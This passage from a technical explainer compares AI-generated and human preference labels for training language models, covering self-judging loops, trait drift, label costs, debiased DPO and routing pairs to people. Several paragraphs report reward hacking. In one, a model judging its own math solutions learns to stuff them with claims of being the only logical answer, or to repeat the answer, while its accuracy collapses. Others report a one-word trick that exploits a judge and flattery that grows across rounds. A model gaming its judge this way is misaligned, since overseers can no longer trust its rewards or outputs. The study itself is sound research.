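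This helps if the model's most likely answer is right, but makes the model confidently wrong if it isn't. Either way, the gains must stop, because after a few rounds the candidate answers barely differ. Real self-judging is less extreme, but the same thing happens to some degree whenever a judge's preferences resemble the policy's.

Song lists loss of diversity as a common effect of preference training, because it concentrates probability on a narrow set of preferred answers. This also leaves fewer useful pairs for the next round. One remedy is to choose a rare answer over a common one when both are good enough. Another is to ask the model for several different answers at once, with an estimate of how likely each is.

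Rentschler and Roberts trained Qwen3 4B on grade-school mathematics problems by having it judge whether its own solutions were right and immediately using each verdict as a reward. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, close to the result with an answer key. When training continued, the reward kept rising but accuracy fell sharply. The model filled its solutions with phrases claiming that its conclusion was the only logical one, or repeated the final answer over and over. Averaging the verdicts of four different models made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse.

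*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tested for personality drift. Small models were given traits such as superstitious optimism, then trained repeatedly with DPO, with the latest model's answers always chosen and the original model's always rejected. No judge was involved, so the experiment imitates users who always like the newest version best. The traits grew round after round, in some runs to an extreme. In one example, sentences became much shorter by the fourth round. The models' expressions of the trait became more varied at first, and variety dropped only in runs where the text became incoherent.

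When the researchers restarted each round from the original model, the traits mostly stopped growing. The traits also mostly stayed level or faded when models only imitated their predecessors' answers. Continual preference training therefore seems riskier than merely training on a model's own text. A developer can limit the drift by restarting from the original model each round and carrying forward only the data.

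### Anchoring the loop

Outside information can keep a loop from drifting. In Rentschler and Roberts' experiment, showing the judge the correct answer on 10% of the problems kept accuracy stable, and showing it on 1% prevented the collapse, though accuracy declined slightly. Egashira and colleagues needed far more checking, with a trusted verdict on every second step, perhaps because the one-word trick in their experiment was much easier to learn than persuading a judge. How much checking a loop needs probably depends on how easily the policy can exploit the unchecked verdicts.

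Tests and answer keys don't change as the policy does, so they are a good standard for repeated rounds, as long as developers keep adding harder problems. But any gap in the tests also remains until someone fixes it.

Fresh human labels can cover qualities that no program measures, and people can react to a new trick when it appears. In 2022, Anthropic updated its reward models and policies about once a week with new comparisons from crowdworkers. This is slow and costly, and it corrects the policy's drift only if people dislike the change. If users enjoy flattery, each new batch of their preferences will push the policy further towards it.

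## Automated labels compared with human labels

A developer who replaces human labels with automated ones might want the new labels to match the human ones, produce an equally good model, and fairly reflect the people who will use the model. A dataset can meet one of these goals without meeting another, so a study that measures only one can't show whether the replacement worked.

### Agreement, quality and representation

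Suppose 85% of a chatbot's users prefer short answers, 15% prefer long ones, and an automated judge always picks the short one. The judge matches 85% of individual users' labels, which is high for a judge. A policy trained on the judge's labels learns to write short answers, and so does a policy trained on labels pooled from all the users. The users as a whole like the two policies equally, but both give 15% of them answers they don't want.

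Agreement with human labels can also be a misleading measure of label quality. A judge that gets 25% of its labels wrong at random can still train a good policy, because random errors largely average out. A judge that agrees with people on 95% of pairs but gets nearly every pair about drug doses wrong would train a more dangerous policy, despite its much higher agreement.

### An early case for substitution

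The best-known direct test comes from Lee and colleagues, whose PaLM 2 labels matched human labels on 78% of summary pairs. For each task, they trained two policies from the same small PaLM 2 model with the same reinforcement learning method. They trained one policy's reward model on existing human labels and the other's on labels from the largest PaLM 2 model. Human raters then ranked both policies' answers alongside those of a baseline without the reinforcement learning.

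Both trained policies wrote longer answers than the baseline, and raters may favour longer answers, so the researchers also estimated how often each policy would have won if the answers had been equally long.

| How often raters preferred | Summaries | Summaries, equal length | Helpful dialogue | Helpful dialogue, equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI feedback over the baseline | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
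| Human feedback over the baseline | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| AI feedback over human feedback | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

Length explains about half of the apparent gain on summaries, whether the labels came from AI or from humans. On the third task, raters marked each answer as harmless or harmful. The policy trained with AI feedback was harmless 88% of the time, compared with 76% for human feedback and 64% for the baseline. A useless refusal counts as harmless, so these figures don't show which policy handled difficult requests best.

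The policies trained with AI labels did as well as or better than those trained with human labels, even though the AI-trained reward models predicted human choices less accurately. On new human-labelled pairs, these reward models were right 74.2% of the time for summaries, 67.8% for helpfulness and 69.7% for harmlessness, compared with 79.3%, 76.0% and 72.1% for the reward models trained on human labels.

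In a second comparison, a reward model trained on labels from a bare question was 77.9% accurate, while one trained on labels from a detailed prompt with reasoning was 74.2% accurate. Yet raters preferred the policy from the detailed prompt 59% of the time. The experiment compared only two policies, but it is a good reason not to choose a labelling method by reward model accuracy alone.

The researchers used a language model to help pick the final version of every policy, so even the human-feedback policy depended partly on AI judgement. Policies with equal win rates can also have different faults. In the summaries that the researchers read, the human-feedback policy sometimes invented plausible details, such as the writer's age, and the AI-feedback policy sometimes wrote run-on sentences. A rating exercise with only 70 examples found no significant difference between the two policies.

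Lee and colleagues also trained a reward model for summaries on AI and human labels together. The resulting policy beat the baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for the policy trained with human labels alone in the same experiment, and raters had no clear preference between the two policies. Pooling treats the two kinds of label as equally trustworthy, which is probably not the best way to combine them. Lee and colleagues suggest using far more AI labels than human ones, or training on AI labels first and then on human labels.

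### Imitating the judge instead

In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) questioned whether labelling is the best use of a strong model. Many open models of the time were first trained to imitate answers from GPT-3.5 and then trained on preference labels from GPT-4. The second stage seemed to help a lot, raising win rates by more than ten points for most models, but GPT-4 could also have produced much better answers than GPT-3.5 for the first stage.

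The researchers therefore had GPT-4 write answers to the same prompts and trained models only to imitate those answers. Imitation alone matched or beat the two-stage method for every model they tried. When GPT-4 supplied both the demonstrations and the labels, the labels added little or nothing. Results with Claude were similar. The model that supplied the labels also judged the final answers, using the same prompt, and this should have favoured the policies trained on its labels.

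A toy example suggests why imitation did so well. If a teacher's answers fall around the 80th percentile of quality and a student's around the 40th, imitation brings the student close to the teacher. Labels on pairs of the student's own answers only identify the better of two mediocre answers, and the student may not have produced an excellent answer to reinforce.

This critique doesn't invalidate the PaLM 2 comparison, because both policies started from the same model and differed in their labels. It does suggest that imitating the large model's summaries might have worked just as well, which Lee and colleagues didn't test. However, their method also worked without a larger model. When the judge was the same size as the policy, raters preferred the trained summaries to the baseline's 68% of the time. In a dialogue experiment where the starting policy itself scored the answers, raters preferred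 the trained policy 66% of the time.

Sharma and colleagues warn against applying their result to human feedback. Writing a detailed answer is hard for people, and they can often recognise a better answer than they would write. A language model, however, can use less compute to write an answer than to read and compare two. The critique also matters most when the policy is far weaker than the judge. It applied much less to Olmo 3, whose developers no longer gained from imitation.

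### Tests with newer judges

Recent studies more often compare an automatically trained policy with its starting point than with a policy trained on human labels. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) is one example. By majority verdict, four model judges preferred the trained policy in 63.3% of comparisons and the original in 13.3%. Human annotators preferred the trained policy in 50.7% and the original in 8.7%, and called the rest ties. Excluding ties, the trained policy won 83% of comparisons with the judges and 85% with the annotators. Both groups favored the same policy overall, but the judges picked a winner in some comparisons that the annotators called ties. The annotators were few and not experts, so this is only a rough check on the judges.

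*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) compared policies trained on the original human labels with policies trained on labels from a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. With DPO, people preferred the policy trained on 50,000 original labels, but with IPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't assume the Bradley–Terry model, they preferred the policy trained on probe labels. DPO was more sensitive to wrong labels. A test of automated labels with one training method therefore may not hold for another.

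Banerjee and colleagues found that synthetic pairs do better at small budgets, which also favours automation for general helpfulness. None of this evidence establishes how a 2026 frontier judge would compare with careful human labelling of the same pairs if people evaluated the resulting policies. Current judges are far more capable than PaLM 2, so they probably match human labellers on summaries and everyday advice, but the evidence from specialist fields is less encouraging.

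### Specialist fields

How closely LLM judges agree with physicians depends on the task. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) reports agreement scores of 0.82 to 0.93 for structured work, such as extracting facts from records, 0.64 to 0.79 for summaries and reports, and 0.47 to 0.71 for diagnosis and safety. Agreement between physicians on diagnosis and safety tasks was only 0.57 to 0.73, so much of the shortfall comes from questions on which physicians also disagree.

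Low agreement among experts is easy to miss because researchers often don't measure it. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a paper on mental health, cites a review of major papers on human feedback in which most method sections gave no figure for agreement between annotators. Without that figure, a developer can't tell whether an automated judge that disagrees with an expert has made a mistake or has taken a position that other experts share.

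Some disagreements look like mistakes. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) had medical experts and DeepSeek-V4-Pro grade open answers. Their agreement was 0.649 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The experts focused on errors that mattered clinically or linguistically, while the model relied more on overlap with the wording of the reference answer and often missed errors that the reference answer didn't cover.

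Judges can also identify the best system but get the rest of the order wrong. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), specialists and frontier models compared AI tools' answers to questions that clinicians had asked while treating patients. The models generally agreed with the specialists about which tool was best. But GPT-5.5's average rank correlation with the specialists was −0.2, meaning it ordered only about 40% of pairs of tools as they did. It also strongly favoured its own answers. Combining several judges gave a correlation of −0.07, still no better than chance.

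That is a serious problem for preference data, which consist mostly of choices between answers that are not the best available. Such a judge might be good enough for a developer who needs only the top answer as a demonstration.

An overall agreement score can hide large differences between criteria. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a study by Williams and colleagues that compared five judges with clinicians on eleven criteria. Even the best judge reproduced the clinicians' ratings on only some of them, and combining judges helped little. *AI Consilium* therefore recommends checking a judge against physicians separately for each criterion. A developer could then automate the labels for the criteria on which the judge passes and pay physicians to label the others.

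The legal evidence is older. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) had GPT-4o grade written answers from a Polish qualifying exam in public procurement law, with the marking criteria and the correct analysis in its prompt. Its scores for style were close to the examiners', but it overlooked many of the legal and logical weaknesses they found. It scored every answer higher than the examiners did and, more importantly for preference pairs, its scores barely differed between much better and much worse answers. Newer models know far more law, so this result is more useful as a guide to testing judges than as a measure of what today's judges can do.

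Automated judges and human experts can also value the same thing to different degrees. In Hou and colleagues' data on scientific answers, researchers were 4.2 percentage points more likely to choose an answer for each standard deviation increase in the content it had that its rival lacked. All four automated judges preferred such content much more strongly. Lee and colleagues advise keeping trained human experts as the standard in medicine, law and employment, where a policy can amplify its judge's biases and cause serious harm.

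### What a label costs

Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost 6 cents and a human one 67 cents. The AI figure uses GPT-4's prices from 2023. For each pair, the judge read 830 tokens and wrote 61, and it did so twice to cover both orders:

2 × (830 × $0.00003 + 61 × $0.00006) ≈ $0.06.

The estimated cost of human labeling is about 67 cents, based on the 304 words an annotator had to read and a commercial rate of about 11 cents per 50 words. Neither this estimate nor the one for automated labeling includes the cost of setting up the process or training annotators.

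Other cost estimates differ widely. Liu and colleagues, who built the Skywork reward models, estimate that a human-annotated pair costs 10 to 70 cents and takes an annotator between ten seconds and five minutes. Lee and colleagues estimate that a human label costs about 11 times as much as an AI label, far below the ratio of 130 calculated from Banerjee and colleagues' figures for helpfulness.

The cost gap between AI and human labels shrinks when the AI judge reasons at length. If the judge in the calculation above wrote 2,000 tokens each time instead of 61, its label would cost 29 cents at the same prices. Hiring experts makes the gap larger. A physician who earns $150 an hour and spends five minutes on a pair costs $12.50 per label, about 200 times the 6-cent AI label.

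A label's price is also a poor guide to its value. When Liu and colleagues added 12 million uncurated pairs to their initial set, their reward model hardly improved. With 290,000 curated pairs, an 8-billion-parameter reward model beat the best earlier open one, which had 70 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues attribute most of their gains to human effort, although people checked only a few per cent of the final pairs and the largest gains came in the automatic second stage. These findings are consistent if the human-checked pairs helped mainly by guiding the automatic curation.

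### Sending some pairs to people

If human labels are scarce, a developer can use them where they help most. In *Hybrid Preferences* (2025), Miranda, Wang and colleagues built a router that assigns each pair to a person or a model for labelling. They started with pairs that had both kinds of label and trained reward models on many mixtures of the two. They then trained another model to predict a reward model's performance based on which kinds of pairs people had labelled. The router chooses the mixture with the highest predicted performance.

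These mixtures of human and AI labels produced better reward models than either kind of label alone. Prompts with a moderate safety concern or moderate complexity benefited most from a human label. Lee and colleagues' attempt at mixing failed, but they pooled the two kinds of label without choosing who should label which pair. A router, which makes that choice, needs a set of pairs with both labels before it can save any human labeling.

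### Correcting a judge with a small human sample

Human labels can also be used to measure a judge's average error and subtract it. Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer the longer of two answers. A judge has labelled a very large collection and prefers the longer answer in 70% of pairs. People have labelled a random sample of the same collection. On that sample, the judge prefers the longer answer 68% of the time and people prefer it 55% of the time. The judge overstates the preference by 13 points, so the corrected estimate is

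70% − (68% − 55%) = 57%.

The human figure of 55% has to be adjusted, because the sample happened to contain slightly fewer pairs in which the longer answer looked better. This is clear from the judge's own figures, which were 68% on the sample and 70% overall.

How much this correction helps depends on how often the judge and people disagree about individual pairs. With 500 doubly labelled pairs, the human labels alone would give 55% with a margin of error of 4.4 points. If the judge and people disagree on 15% of pairs, the corrected estimate has a margin of 3.2 points. At 25% disagreement, which is common for judges, the margin is 4.2 points, so the judge's huge set of labels adds almost nothing. Above about 26%, this simple correction gives a wider margin than the human labels alone.

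Developers still need some trustworthy labels, however many cheap ones they have. In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied how to divide a budget between true values and cheaper human comparisons of two AI predictions. They showed that if the share of true values is negligible, the estimate can converge to a wrong value no matter how much other data the developer buys. The comparisons are worth buying only if they add enough information for their price. This result is about estimating a quantity. Training a policy is a harder problem, but the same bias arises there.

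### Debiased DPO

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the same subtraction to the DPO loss. Let L_judge be the average loss on a large set of pairs with the judge's labels. For each of n further pairs that people have labelled, the judge supplies a label too, and the developer computes the loss ℓ both ways. The corrected loss is

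L = L_judge − (1/n) Σ wᵢ [ ℓᵢ(judge's label) − ℓᵢ(human label) ].

The weight wᵢ is needed because the two sets may contain different kinds of answers. It is large for pairs that would be common in the judge's set but are rare in the human set. When the answers in both sets come from the same source, every weight is 1.

If the judge and the person agree, the two losses are equal and the pair contributes nothing. If they disagree and the policy gives the judge's choice a scaled margin of 0.5, the loss is 0.47 with the judge's label and 0.97 with the person's, as in the earlier DPO example. Subtracting the difference of −0.5 adds 0.5 to the total before averaging. In general, each disagreement adds a penalty equal to the margin of the judge's choice, so training reduces that margin. If the judge chose the longer answer in most disagreements, the policy learns to rely less on length, including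 on pairs that nobody checked.

The penalty is linear and has no minimum, so a flexible policy could keep reducing its loss by lowering the margin on a few human-labelled pairs indefinitely. The paper rules this out in its guarantees by assuming that rewards stay within fixed limits.

The experiments used judges with deliberate biases. One favoured whichever film review came first, one favoured longer summaries, and one favoured dialogue answers it was likely to have written itself. The judges agreed with the target labels only 63% to 67% of the time. By default, 20% of the data had target labels. The table gives win rates against the untrained model's reviews, the reference summaries and the dialogue dataset's preferred answers.

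| Training | Film reviews | Summaries, Claude as judge | Summaries, GPT as judge | Dialogue, Claude as judge | Dialogue, GPT as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on mixed labels | 83.1% | 71.8% | 71.9% | 57.0% | 53.8% |
| Debiased DPO | 86.8% | 74.6% | 74.1% | 59.7% | 55.4% |
| DPO on target labels only | 89.9% | 81.6% | 77.2% | 64.5% | 58.9% |

The correction helped in every column. With Claude as judge, it closed 29% of the gap to target labels for summaries and 35% for dialogue. The dialogue gains are roughly within the margin of error. On summaries, debiased DPO also led by 69.5% to 67.1% when only 5% of the data had target labels. Most of the benefit came from the subtraction, since setting all the weights to 1 lowered the summary result by only 0.6 points.

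However, none of the target labels came from people. Claude Haiku 5.5 stood in for human annotators on summaries and dialogue, and a sentiment classifier on film reviews. The experiments therefore show that the method can move a policy away from one model's biases and towards another model's preferences. The GPT judge played no part in training, so its verdicts are some evidence of a more general improvement. But Claude is a single labeller, whereas human annotators disagree with each other, which makes a judge's average error harder to measure. Xia and colleagues also designed the biases to be large, and a better judge would leave less to correct.

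### People who differ from the average

A correction towards the average human label still leaves out people who aren't average. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, propose choosing whose labels to buy with this in mind. A small model first predicts which answer each person would prefer, based on a profile. The researchers then estimate which predictions are most likely to be badly wrong. If p is the small model's probability for one answer and μ is the average probability from three larger models, the expected squared error is

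μ(1 − p)² + (1 − μ)p².

Suppose p = 0.9. If μ is also 0.9, the expected error is 0.09, and a human label would add little. If μ is 0.4, the expected error is 0.49. A prediction of 0.5 always has an expected error of 0.25, so this rule prioritizes checking a confident prediction that conflicts with other models' predictions over checking an uncertain one.

The method then multiplies this error by two weights, one that is higher for any group the developer has chosen to prioritise and one that is higher for people whose preferences the current labels predict badly. In the main setting, a question to someone with a label quality of 0.75 counts about 1.6 times as much as the same question to someone at 0.85, and this difference shrinks as the first person's labels improve.

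With human labels for 20% of the pairs, policies trained this way recovered 75% to 86% of the difference between using only AI labels and using only true labels. Choosing the pairs about which the small model was most uncertain recovered 40% to 49%. But the total difference was small, probably one or two points on the researchers' measure of how well a policy predicts preferences.

Giving some people priority can lower label quality for others. When the researchers doubled the weight of a randomly chosen 10% of people and removed the extra weight for badly predicted ones, more than a third of the labelling budget went to that 10%. Their label quality rose by 9 to 10 points, but quality fell on average and for the worst-served people. The researchers also proved that maximising average quality can leave one group below an acceptable level even when the budget could have met every group's needs.

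The data included profiles from Africa, Asia, Europe and North America. Before any human labels, average quality was between 81.3% and 81.9% in all four regions, while the worst-served tenth within each region scored 77% to 78%. The profiles' preferences were synthetic, so these scores can't show that models understand real people in the four regions equally well, though they might suggest that individual differences matter more than regional ones. Thirteen human raters also ranked some of the trained policies' answers, but they judged how well each answer suited a written profile rather than whether they liked it themselves.

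Real communities can differ much more from a judge, as GPT-5.1's frequent disagreement with Reddit users showed. Human labels have a similar weakness if the labellers are unlike the users. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared models' answers with US opinion surveys and found left-leaning tendencies in some models trained on human feedback. The models also poorly reflected the views of people over 65 and of widowed people. To fix this, a developer would have to recruit people from the groups missing from the data, rather than buy more labels from the same annotators, and report results for each group separately.
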